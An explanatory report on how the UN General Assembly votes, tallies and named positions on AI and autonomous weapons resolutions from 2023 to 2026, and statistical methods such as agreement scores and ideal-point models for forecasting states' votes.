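# Predicting How States Will Vote on AI and Autonomous Weapons at the UN General Assembly

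## How the General Assembly votes

All 193 member states of the United Nations (UN) sit in the General Assembly, each with one vote. The Assembly debates international questions of almost every kind, adopts resolutions, approves the UN budget and elects the members of other UN bodies. Since 2023 it has voted repeatedly on artificial intelligence (AI) and on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Political scientists have used Assembly votes for decades to measure where governments stand. The main attraction of the data, according to Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby (2022) in *Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly*, is that they cover essentially every country over a long period. The same data might help predict how states will vote on AI, but only for someone who knows how an Assembly vote comes about.

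### From draft to resolution

Most resolutions pass through one of six Main Committees, and every member state sits on all six. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security, and the Second Committee handles economic and financial matters. The committees do most of their work between September and December. Each sends the drafts it approves to the plenary, the full Assembly, which takes the final vote. Some agenda items go directly to the plenary.

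One government, the main sponsor, usually writes the draft and looks for support. Other governments can co-sponsor it through an online portal listed in the United Nations' *Delegates Handbook* (2026). The sponsor then "tables" the draft, which means formally submitting it under an agenda item. The UN Secretariat translates the draft into six languages and circulates it, normally no later than the day before any vote.

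States can co-sponsor a draft until the Assembly or committee acts on it. In the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), the committee's secretary announces just before a vote that Burundi and the Congo have joined the co-sponsors of a Russian and Chinese draft on outer space. The list of co-sponsors gives forecasters an early, partial count of yes votes. The published resolution omits the list, so forecasters need to consult the draft and the meeting record.

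States negotiate the wording in informal meetings, many of which leave no record. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs describes the usual tools in a 2017 handbook on the Assembly. Sponsors circulate compilation texts, which use square brackets to show the words each state wants to add or delete. When a deal looks close, they may place the text under a "silence procedure", in which it counts as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline.

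According to the Swiss handbook, committee sponsors normally submit a draft first and negotiate afterwards, but practice varies. Mexico began consultations in July 2025 on a draft about AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons, and presented the result at the end of October. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico's delegate assures the meeting that the text would cost nothing and set up no new process. Such assurances make a draft easier to support, but they also make a yes vote weaker evidence of what a government would accept in a stronger text.

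At the same meeting, the chair set out the order of business for the voting phase. Delegations first make general statements. Those that wish to can then give an explanation of vote, a statement of the reasons for their vote, before voting begins. The committee next votes on all the drafts in a thematic cluster, one after another without interruption, and delegations can explain their votes again afterward. Sponsors may not give an explanation of vote on their own draft.

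These statements can matter more than the vote itself, because they can show that governments on opposite sides of a vote largely agree on the issue. On 4 November 2025, Mexico and New Zealand raised almost the same worry about a Russian draft on not being the first to place weapons in outer space. Both were concerned that a promise not to be first might imply a right to place weapons there after another state had. Mexico supported the draft but put on record that it accepted no such right. New Zealand voted no, partly because of this concern.

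The plenary takes up the committee's report a few weeks later and normally acts without debate. By custom, it adopts by consensus any text that passed by consensus in committee, and votes again on any text that went to a vote. States can still contest a text at this stage. In December 2024, according to the United Nations account of the meeting, opponents forced a separate plenary vote on one paragraph of an outer space resolution and proposed two amendments. The Assembly kept the paragraph and rejected the amendments. Governments also have time to reconsider between the two votes, so a state's plenary vote can differ from its committee vote on the same text.

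### Yes, no, abstain or stay away

A delegation can vote yes, vote no, abstain or be absent. The entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) lists 166 yes votes, 3 no votes, 15 abstentions and 9 "non-voting" members, which add up to the full membership of 193.

Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure*, decisions need a majority of the members "present and voting", which means only those who vote yes or no. An ordinary resolution therefore passes when yes votes outnumber no votes, however many states abstain. A quorum of more than half the members, currently 97, must be present for any decision.

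A resolution does not need the support of most of the world's states to pass. In August 2025, the Assembly adopted a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics, by 114 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions. The other 59 members recorded no position. Two yes votes would have been enough to adopt the text over the single no if all other members had abstained.

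In plenary, "important questions" need a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, so Y must be at least twice N. These include recommendations on the maintenance of international peace and security, the admission and expulsion of members, and the budget. The same threshold applies to amendments and single paragraphs of drafts on these questions. The Assembly sometimes votes on whether a draft is an important question, and that vote needs only a simple majority. The United Nations' *Rules of Procedure of the General Assembly* (2025), the current edition, require only a simple majority in committee on every subject, so a draft could in principle pass the First Committee and then fail in plenary. The autonomous weapons resolutions have passed by margins that satisfy either rule.

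Ties are rare. A tied vote in committee defeats the draft at once. If the plenary vote is tied, the plenary votes again within 48 hours, and a second tie defeats the draft.

Absence is the hardest of the four choices to interpret because the voting record has the same blank whatever the reason. A small mission may have nobody free to send, and a state that has fallen behind on its UN dues can lose its vote. Other delegations leave on purpose, a practice known as strategic absence. Inter Press Service's *When UN Elections Were Once Tainted by Trade-Offs, Cheque Book Diplomacy* (2026) reports that an Italian ambassador, Francesco Paolo Fulci, called this the "toilet factor" and proposed portable toilets at the back of the hall so that delegates could still vote.

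A delegate who presses the wrong button or arrives late can tell the Secretariat how the delegation meant to vote. The meeting record then carries a note, often a footnote, but Fjelstul and colleagues point out that the official tally and list of votes do not change. Anyone building a careful dataset has to choose between the recorded vote and the intended one.

### Separate votes on paragraphs

Any state can ask for a separate vote on part of a draft, even just a few words. If another state objects, up to two speakers on each side may address the request before the meeting votes on whether to allow it. States vote on the parts first and then on the whole text. If they reject every operative paragraph (the numbered paragraphs that contain the decisions and requests), the whole draft is rejected.

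Opponents can also propose amendments to a draft, and delegates vote first on the amendment furthest in substance from the original. Or they can move to adjourn debate on the draft, which blocks any vote on it if a simple majority agrees.

Paragraph votes let a government support a resolution while rejecting part of it. In November 2025 the First Committee voted on one preambular paragraph of a Russian draft on an arms race in outer space and kept it by 112 to 49, with 6 abstentions. Minutes later it approved the whole text by 119 to 49, with 7 abstentions. Eight more delegations took part in the second vote, which shows that turnout can change between votes on the same draft.

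Contested texts can attract many such requests. When the First Committee approved its first draft resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, it held 11 votes besides the one on the whole text, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. These votes are valuable evidence because they show which words a government could not accept, while the vote on the full text shows only whether it could accept the text as a whole.

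### Adoption without a vote

The General Assembly adopts most resolutions without a vote. The presiding officer assumes that members will adopt a draft this way unless at least one state requests a vote. Adoption by consensus therefore means that no state requested a vote. It differs from unanimity, in which states vote and all vote the same way. A government with serious reservations can let a draft pass without a vote and then state its objections for the record.

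The General Assembly's rules allow both recorded votes, in which each state's choice is published, and bare counts, in which only the totals are. Bare counts have fallen out of use for resolutions. Fjelstul and colleagues found none between the 49th session, which opened in 1994, and the 75th. Resolutions in recent decades therefore have either a full list of states' positions or no list.

Sponsors have a practical reason to prefer consensus. When diplomats cannot agree on new wording, they reuse phrases from earlier resolutions as "agreed language", and a phrase carries more weight if it comes from a text adopted by consensus rather than by vote. The Assembly votes only when at least one government requests it, so the voting record available to forecasters over-represents disagreement and depends on the habits of the few governments that make such requests. The United States, for example,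 requested the August 2025 vote on the Commonwealth of Independent States. At the same meeting, the Assembly adopted a major AI text by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

### What a resolution can oblige

General Assembly resolutions are recommendations to governments, except for decisions on what members must pay towards the regular and peacekeeping budgets, which are binding. Resolutions also bind parts of the UN itself, so the Assembly can order a report from the Secretary-General or create a new body. Its August 2025 resolution on AI set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a global dialogue on AI governance. The Assembly cannot require a state to regulate a company or give up a weapon. That takes a treaty or protocol, which binds the states that join it.

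The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the Geneva forum on autonomous weapons, has fewer members than the Assembly. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, puts attendance at its November 2026 conference at more than 120 states. The CCW decides by consensus, so one government can block or weaken a text that the Assembly would pass easily. AP reports in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that Russian opposition tempered the outcome there.

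### Groups that coordinate

Governments rarely decide their positions alone. Many belong to groups that meet before a vote, privately agree on a position and appoint one member to speak for all. Group chairs speak before individual states, and groups can submit draft resolutions, but only states can vote.

- **The Group of 77** is a coalition of developing countries and often speaks as "the Group of 77 and China". It is most active on economic and development questions. Iraq spoke for it in August 2025 and called for the full inclusion of developing countries in AI governance.
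- **The Non-Aligned Movement**, founded in Belgrade in 1961, grew out of the wish to stand apart from both Cold War camps, and it tables disarmament texts of its own. Inter Press Service recalls that in the 1970s and 1980s its 116 members rarely broke ranks. One Sri Lankan instruction told new delegates caught by a surprise vote to watch Yugoslavia on one side and India on the other.
- **The European Union** has no vote, but its member states do, and it delivers joint statements on their behalf. Neighbours often attach themselves to these. Nine other states, among them Norway and Ukraine, aligned with an EU statement in the First Committee on 30 October 2025.
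- **The African Group** is one of the five regional groups through which the UN shares out seats in elections. It also sponsors resolutions, including one on Africa's nuclear-weapon-free zone.

A state can belong to several diplomatic groups. At that October meeting, Egypt presented one draft in its own name, another for the Arab Group and a third as coordinator of the New Agenda Coalition, which works for nuclear disarmament. States that share a common statement may still vote differently. Researchers reserve the term "voting bloc" for states that vote alike more often than chance or a shared interest in one issue would explain, so whether a diplomatic group is also a voting bloc has to be tested against its members' voting records.

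### Three families of AI text

The Assembly's AI texts fall into three groups. The first concerns AI governance and development: access to the technology, helping poorer countries build skills, and international bodies such as the panel of experts. These questions fit the work of both the plenary and the Second Committee.

The second family concerns AI in the military domain and belongs to the First Committee. It covers uses from intelligence analysis to nuclear command, which Mexico's draft addresses. A draft from November 2024 distinguishes this family from the third. According to the United Nations' summary, the Secretary-General would collect states' views with a focus on areas "other than lethal autonomous weapons systems".

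The third family of resolutions, also handled in the First Committee, covers autonomous weapons. It began with a draft that the committee approved on 1 November 2023, reported in the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, and the subject has come back every year since. A government may want more UN work on AI for development and less on autonomous weapons, so its position on one family is at best a clue to its position on another.

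### What there is to forecast

The easiest thing to predict about a vote is the total, because resolutions return from year to year with small changes and last year's result is a fair guess at this year's. But the total can stay almost the same while individual states change their votes in opposite directions.

Forecasting each state's vote is harder, and a forecaster can score well without knowing anything about the states. Guessing "yes" for every member on autonomous weapons in December 2024 would have been right for 166 of 193, or 86 percent. A useful method must also correctly predict some of the 27 that did not vote yes.

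The third target is which states will later join a treaty. A model could predict every Assembly vote correctly and still get this wrong, because a yes vote commits a government to very little, while joining a treaty means accepting legal duties and usually winning approval at home. States that vote for talks can also hope for quite different results from them.

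## How states have voted on AI since 2023

Since November 2023, states have cast recorded votes on all three families of AI texts. The resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI in general have passed by very large margins each time. The Assembly adopted its AI governance texts by consensus until February 2026, when it voted on who should sit on its new scientific panel.

In the table below, each tally gives yes votes, no votes and abstentions in that order. A dash marks a gap.

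| Text | Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164-5-8 | 152 in favour |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 161-3-13 | 166-3-15 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156-5-8 | 164-6-7 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | 163 in favour | — |
| Military AI, 2024 | 165-2-6 | — |
| Military AI, 2025 | 163-5-5 | 167-5-5 |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 115-8-44 | 118-9-44 |
| "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, March 2024 | none | consensus |
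| Closing the AI access gap, July 2024 | none | consensus |
| Scientific panel and global dialogue, August 2025 | none | consensus |
| Members of the scientific panel, February 2026 | none | adopted by vote over US objections |
| Russian draft on AI governance, November 2026 | 79-57-47 | due in December 2026 |

Committee and plenary tallies should not be compared with each other because turnout differs. *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, gives the committee's yes vote for that year. The plenary yes vote a few weeks later was 164. Between 2024 and 2025, the yes vote fell by five in committee and by two in plenary, and turnout fell by more than that in each. Comparing the 2025 committee's 156 with the 2024 plenary's 166 would wrongly suggest that ten states had stopped supporting the resolution. Among the states that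 voted, the yes share was between 90 and 93 percent in all five complete tallies.

Published figures also contain mistakes. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives 166 yes votes for the 2025 committee vote on military AI, but the United Nations' official *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) gives 163 and names every state. The association also dates the committee's vote on nuclear command to 6 November, a week after it took place. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) prints the plenary tally on nuclear command under the heading "First Committee Resolution".

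The UN's own records can also mislead. The UN General Assembly library entry for the 2025 autonomous weapons resolution lists China and Russia as additional sponsors, although China abstained and Russia voted no. The note on sponsors cites the Assembly's 51st meeting, but the Assembly adopted the resolution at its 52nd, so the names probably belong to another text. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), from the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, is useful for cross-checking because it shows the committee and plenary results for each draft side by side and names the states that requested the votes. The programme keeps a similar page for 2025.

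### Who voted no or abstained

Which states voted each way matters more than the totals for predicting the next vote. The states' names for the 2024 vote on autonomous weapons come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), and those for the other votes come from UN meeting summaries.

| Vote | No | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, committee 2023 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
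| Autonomous weapons, plenary 2024 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Ukraine; also China, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye |
| Autonomous weapons, plenary 2025 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
| Military AI, committee 2024 | North Korea, Russia | Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia, Syria |
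| Military AI, plenary 2025 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |
| AI in nuclear command, plenary 2025 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | 44 states, discussed below |

On autonomous weapons, Belarus and Russia voted no in all three of these votes, and China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained in all three. Thirteen states voted no or abstained in the 2023 committee vote, and thirteen did in the 2025 plenary vote, but only eight states were in both groups. India, Mali, Niger, Syria and the United Arab Emirates left the group, and Argentina, Burundi, Nicaragua, Poland and the United States joined it.

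The 2024 list was longer because six eastern European states abstained: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. A year later only Poland still abstained, and none of the other five voted no.

### What the autonomous weapons texts contained

The first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, set up very little. The Assembly stressed an "urgent need" to address the concerns raised by these weapons, asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views in a report, and put the subject on the next year's agenda. This still went further than the year before, when 70 states delivered a joint statement in the First Committee (Stop Killer Robots, 2023).

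Austria proposed the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons with 27 co-sponsors. According to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, the Assembly affirmed that international humanitarian, human rights and criminal law apply to these weapons. It also reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The resolution also set up talks in New York in 2025, which Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) describes as the first to include all states. The talks brought in governments that were not parties to the CCW.

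In 2025 the Assembly went further on substance but left the work with the CCW, calling on the convention's members to complete a set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiations" (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). It also encouraged states to hold more exchanges on the legal, technological, ethical, humanitarian and security aspects of the subject.

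The texts have therefore moved closer to treaty negotiations without losing much support. However, a vote for the 2025 resolution doesn't necessarily show support for a treaty, because a government could cast it in New York knowing that it could still block consensus in Geneva.

In October 2026, 163 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That is seven more than in the previous year's committee vote and one fewer than in 2023.

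### Where the yes camp split in 2023

In 2023, the First Committee voted separately on seven preambular (introductory) and four operative paragraphs of the first draft resolution on autonomous weapons before voting on the whole draft. The United Nations summary of the meeting gives the content of each paragraph and the result of each vote. Nine of the eleven are below.

| Subject of the paragraph | Yes | No | Abstain |
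|---|---|---|---|
| International law applies to autonomous weapons | 148 | 1 | 12 |
| New military technology raises serious challenges | 151 | 0 | 11 |
| Risk of an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict | 149 | 1 | 13 |
| A Human Rights Council resolution on military technology | 148 | 5 | 8 |
| The contribution of international and regional conferences | 147 | 4 | 11 |
| The contribution of UN bodies, the Red Cross, campaigners and industry | 152 | 0 | 12 |
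| The Secretary-General's own efforts on the issue | 152 | 0 | 13 |
| Urgent need to act, in particular through the CCW's expert group | 154 | 0 | 12 |
| A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 150 | 0 | 16 |
| **Draft as a whole** | 164 | 5 | 8 |

Each paragraph received 10 to 17 fewer yes votes than the whole draft, mostly because of lower turnout rather than dissent among supporters. Between 161 and 166 delegations voted on each paragraph, and 177 voted on the whole draft.

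The named votes also suggest a small split. Thirteen states voted no or abstained on the paragraph about the Human Rights Council, and twelve of them also voted no or abstained on the whole draft. The exception, Nicaragua, neither opposed the whole draft nor abstained on it.

The paragraph on the Secretary-General's report drew the most abstentions, 16. Only 13 states voted against the whole draft or abstained on it, so at least three of the 16 must have voted yes or not taken part in the final vote. The paragraph that steered the work toward the CCW's expert group won the most yes votes. Supporters were slightly more united behind the existing forum in Geneva than behind new work in New York, but the difference is only four abstentions, which is weak evidence.

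Delegates' explanations of vote show a much wider division than the vote count does. The United States voted yes but said it did not support a parallel process or anything else that would undermine the central role of the CCW's experts. Egypt also voted yes, and argued that an algorithm must never fully control a decision to kill or harm people. Russia voted no and opposed both a legally binding instrument and a moratorium. The American position in 2023 on a new process outside the CCW was closer to Russia's than their votes suggest.

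India and Russia both voted against the whole draft but objected to different parts of it. India was the only state to vote against the paragraph on international law and the one on an arms race. Russia did not vote against either, and its delegate told the committee that international law already applies fully to these weapons and needs no adaptation.

Opponents asked for even more paragraph votes in 2024. That December, the plenary voted separately on 19 paragraphs of the autonomous weapons text and kept them all. Only three states then voted against the text as a whole.

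### Military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea introduced the first resolution on military AI in 2024, with more than 60 co-sponsors. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* describes a text that offered something to both governments that wanted help and those that wanted restraint. The resolution called on states to share knowledge voluntarily with developing countries, and asked the Secretary-General for a report summarising states' views and cataloguing the rules that governments and others had already proposed.

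In 2025 the sponsors added three days of informal exchanges, to be held in Geneva in 2026. The Dutch delegate told the First Committee that they did not "presume a fixed endpoint", according to the UN's automatic transcript. The main change in the vote was that Burundi, Israel and the United States joined North Korea and Russia in voting no. Ethiopia, which had abstained in 2024, voted yes.

China, Poland and Türkiye voted yes in committee in 2025 on this text, which covers military AI in general, and then abstained in plenary on the text about autonomous weapons.

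In the official list for the 2025 committee vote on military AI, Argentina and Iran both abstained on the whole text but voted differently on its paragraphs. Argentina abstained on operative paragraph 7, voted yes on paragraph 8, and voted no on paragraphs 9 and 10. Iran voted no on paragraphs 7 and 8 and abstained on the other two. The United States opposed all four paragraphs but voted for another one in the same text. Burundi and North Korea voted on none of these paragraphs and voted only on the whole text, which they opposed.

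### AI in nuclear command

Mexico's 2025 draft was much narrower than the general texts on military AI. In its first operative paragraph, the Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that integrate AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. Fifteen other states co-sponsored it, compared with 63 for the military AI text.

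The First Committee approved it on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The no votes came from Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Central African Republic, which had not voted in committee, cast a ninth no vote in plenary.

Of the nine states that have nuclear weapons, six voted no, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. All 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons abstained, and the three that have them voted no. The other 15 abstentions in committee came from Belarus, Bhutan, Bosnia and Herzegovina, China, Fiji, Georgia, India, Japan, the Marshall Islands, Monaco, Mongolia, Pakistan, Serbia, South Korea and Ukraine.

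European Union members split three ways on this vote. Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, which are outside NATO, voted yes, France voted no, and the other 22 members abstained. American allies outside Europe also split, with Australia voting yes and Japan and South Korea abstaining. A model that assumed all EU members or all US allies would vote the same way would have mispredicted some of these votes.

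The committee also voted on two paragraphs separately. It kept the sixth preambular paragraph by 94 to 8, with 47 abstentions, and the fourth operative paragraph by 101 to 7, with 43. Some states moved in unexpected directions between these votes:

- Belgium, Canada and Japan supported the operative paragraph and then abstained on the whole.
- South Korea voted against the preambular paragraph but only abstained on the operative one and on the whole.
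- North Korea abstained on both paragraphs and then voted no on the whole.
- Laos and Liberia abstained on both paragraphs and then voted yes on the whole.

Belgium and Canada were the only NATO members to vote yes on any part of the text. That makes them the most likely members to support a softer version, though two votes on one paragraph are weak evidence.

Turnout was also lower on nuclear command. At the plenary meeting in December, 171 states voted on that text, compared with 177 each on the autonomous weapons and military AI texts. Some states may have skipped the vote to avoid taking a position. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no on all three texts at that meeting.

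### AI governance: from consensus to a vote

For two years, the Assembly held no recorded votes on AI governance resolutions. The United States led the first, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which was adopted in March 2024 with 123 co-sponsors, including China. China led another in July 2024, on closing the gap in access to AI between richer and poorer countries. Both passed by consensus, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* relays the Associated Press's view that the two rivals had been cooperating on these first steps. The August 2025 resolution creating the scientific panel and the global dialogue on AI governance also passed by consensus.

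The agreement broke down in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts by a vote, over American objections. The dispute was partly about individuals. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Ukraine abstained because the list included Andrei Neznamov, a Russian expert on AI regulation. This abstention is not evidence of Ukraine's view of AI governance, so coding it in a dataset as doubt about the panel would be a mistake.

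### The Russian draft of November 2026

In late November 2026 the Second Committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, a more even split than on any earlier AI text.

Reports differ on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives 47. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives 42. Turnout at the same meeting supports the higher figure. With 47 abstentions, 183 states took part in the AI vote, the same number as for a draft on sand and dust storms and one fewer than for a draft on trade. With 42, five fewer states would have taken part in the AI vote than in the vote on sand and dust storms.

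The date is also a little uncertain. EconoTimes puts the vote on 25 November, but Sputnik published its story on the evening of 24 November, New York time, so the committee must have voted by then.

The draft was about civilian uses of AI. It would have the Assembly affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI in development, and it addressed support for the scientific panel and the global dialogue. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, presents it mainly as a text in support of those two bodies. Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, made a more political case, saying that the states in favour wanted to build their digital future without the diktat of certain countries and corporations (quoted in Aleshin, 2026, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*).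 Aleshin adds that the drafters wanted wider access to AI for developing countries and no monopoly for a chosen few.

Most of the objections that EconoTimes reports were about procedure:

- Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment. It also accused the sponsors of trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun.
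- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.
- The United Kingdom pointed to the vote itself as proof that the text lacked consensus.
- The United States objected to the content, arguing that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others.

Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted no. If all 27 EU members voted in line with Ireland's statement, they and the other named opponents account for 36 of the 57 no votes.

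Russia replied that the draft created no duplicate processes, and Cuba argued that developing countries needed a real part in making the technology and setting its rules. Mexico voted yes but asked for respect for the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained, saying that money had not been secured for poorer countries to take part in the next dialogue.

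The 57 no votes on the Russian draft do not show opposition to UN work on AI. None of those states had asked for a vote in August 2025, when the Assembly created the two bodies that the draft was meant to support. The committee decided 12 of its 13 texts by vote at the meeting where it voted on the Russian draft, so holding a vote was not unusual, but the number of no votes was. The drafts on trade and dust storms drew three no votes each.

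It is hard to tell how much of this was a reaction to Russia as the sponsor. China's 2024 text also dealt with access for developing countries, and it passed by consensus. But the sponsor, the wording, the year and the US administration were all different, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

### How the votes divide

Among states that voted in plenary in 2025, 93 percent supported the autonomous weapons text and 94 percent supported the military AI text. On the nuclear command text, 69 percent voted in favor, 26 percent abstained and 5 percent voted against. In committee, 43 percent voted for the Russian draft, 26 percent abstained and 31 percent voted against.

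States split differently on the two divided votes. Switzerland and Paraguay supported the text on nuclear command and opposed the Russian draft, while Russia did the reverse. On the nuclear text, states split by whether they had nuclear weapons or belonged to NATO. On the Russian draft, the known no votes came mostly from Western states and their partners, including several that had voted yes on nuclear command.

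Guessing "yes" for all 193 members would have been right for 85 percent of them on autonomous weapons in December 2025, 61 percent on nuclear command and 41 percent on the Russian draft.

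## Estimating a state's position from its votes

To do better than guessing "yes" for every state, a forecaster needs a measure of each state's position before the vote. The simplest measure is how often two states vote the same way. Many researchers now prefer a statistical model that places every state on a common scale, because agreement can rise or fall even when neither government has changed its policy.

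### Agreement scores

An agreement score compares two states on every resolution where both voted. One common version, which Signorino and Ritter proposed in 1999, codes a no as −1, an abstention as 0 and a yes as +1. For each resolution, subtract one state's code from the other's and square the result. If D is the sum of these squares over N shared votes, the score is

S = 1 − D / (4N)

S ranges from 0, for two states that always cast opposite yes and no votes, to 1, for two that always vote alike. Suppose two states vote on four resolutions. They vote the same way on the first two, one votes yes and the other no on the third, and one votes yes and the other abstains on the fourth. D is then 0 + 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, and S is 1 − 5/16, or about 0.69.

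This formula gives 0.75 of a point when one state abstains and the other votes yes or no. Fjelstul and colleagues describe work on development banks that instead gives half a point in that case, and also when one of the two states is absent.

An analyst must also decide how to count texts adopted by consensus. The US State Department reports to Congress each year on how often other governments vote with the United States. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, which reproduces the figures, the department counts every country as agreeing on a resolution that passes without a vote. In 2024, 95 of the 342 draft resolutions went to a vote. Under that rule, a government that opposed the United States on all 95 would still be counted as agreeing with it 72 percent of the time.

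More seriously, these scores can change when the agenda does, even if no state changes its position. Suppose two states agree on every disarmament resolution, but one votes yes and the other no on every Middle East resolution. In a year with 80 disarmament votes and 20 Middle East votes, they score 0.80. In a year with 50 of each, they score 0.50. The real agenda is lopsided enough for this to matter. The State Department's *Voting Practices in the United Nations for 2019* puts Israel-related issues at about a quarter of the resolutions adopted by vote, and warns that they significantly affect the agreement figures.

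An agreement score also can't show which of two states moved. The research firm Focaldata uses weighted correlations between votes to place countries on an axis from the United States to China. The Guardian published results from this work and described the world as moving closer to China. Erik Voeten, who maintains a widely used set of position estimates, disagreed in Good Authority's *The world isn't moving away from the U.S* (2026). He compared votes on the same resolutions from one year to the next. The United States changed its vote on 12 of them in 2025, its highest number in any year, while 104 countries changed none of theirs. Most of the lost agreement therefore came from changes in U.S. votes.

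States that vote yes on almost everything will agree with each other whatever their reasons. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) ran into this problem after asking four AI language models to vote on 5,555 past resolutions. GPT-5 supported 97 percent of them and agreed most with Timor-Leste, with a score of 0.98. Among the five permanent members of the Security Council, GPT-5's agreement score for 2001–2025 was highest with China, which also votes yes on most resolutions. But the ideal-point model, which gives more weight to votes that separate states clearly, placed GPT-5 closest to Russia.

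### The ideal-point model

*Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) uses a model that estimates the positions of states and the characteristics of resolutions together. Each state has an ideal point for each year, a number that places it on a scale of policy positions. The model ranks abstention between no and yes, although not every abstention is a halfway position.

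A state's inclination to support a particular text is a hidden number Z:

Z = β × θ + ε

- **θ (theta)** is the state's ideal point that year.
- **β (beta)** is the resolution's discrimination, or how sharply it separates states at different places on the scale.
- **ε (epsilon)** is random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It covers everything else that might affect the vote.

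Every resolution also has two cutpoints, c₁ and c₂, with c₁ the lower. The state votes no if Z is below c₁, abstains if Z lies between them and votes yes if Z is above c₂. If Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x, then:

- P(no) = Φ(c₁ − βθ)
- P(abstain) = Φ(c₂ − βθ) − Φ(c₁ − βθ)
- P(yes) = 1 − Φ(c₂ − βθ)

The direction of the scale is a convention. Bailey and colleagues put the United States and its allies on the positive side, and Russia starts on the negative side. In the formulas above, states closer to the American end are less likely to support a resolution with a negative β and more likely to support one with a positive β. Numbering the votes from yes to no, instead of from no to yes, reverses the signs of β and the cutpoints but doesn't change the probabilities.

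Take an invented resolution with a discrimination of −1 and cutpoints of −1.5 and −0.5. For a state at +2, βθ is −2. Its probability of voting no is Φ(−1.5 + 2) = Φ(0.5), or 0.69. Its probability of voting no or abstaining is Φ(−0.5 + 2) = Φ(1.5), or 0.93, so it abstains with probability 0.24 and votes yes with probability 0.07. The same calculation for other states gives:

| Ideal point | Yes | Abstain | No |
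|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| +1 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| +2 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.69 |

Dividing each cutpoint by the discrimination puts the two cutpoints at +0.5 and +1.5 on the states' scale. Without noise, every state below +0.5 would vote yes, every state above +1.5 would vote no, and those in between would abstain. With noise, abstention is the most likely vote only between about +0.8 and +1.2. A forecast that names only each state's most likely vote will therefore tend to predict too few abstentions.

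Discrimination determines how much a vote reveals about a state's position. Suppose a second resolution has the same two switching places, +0.5 and +1.5, but a discrimination of only −0.2. The state at −1 votes yes with probability 0.62 and the state at +2 with probability 0.38, so the resolution barely separates them.

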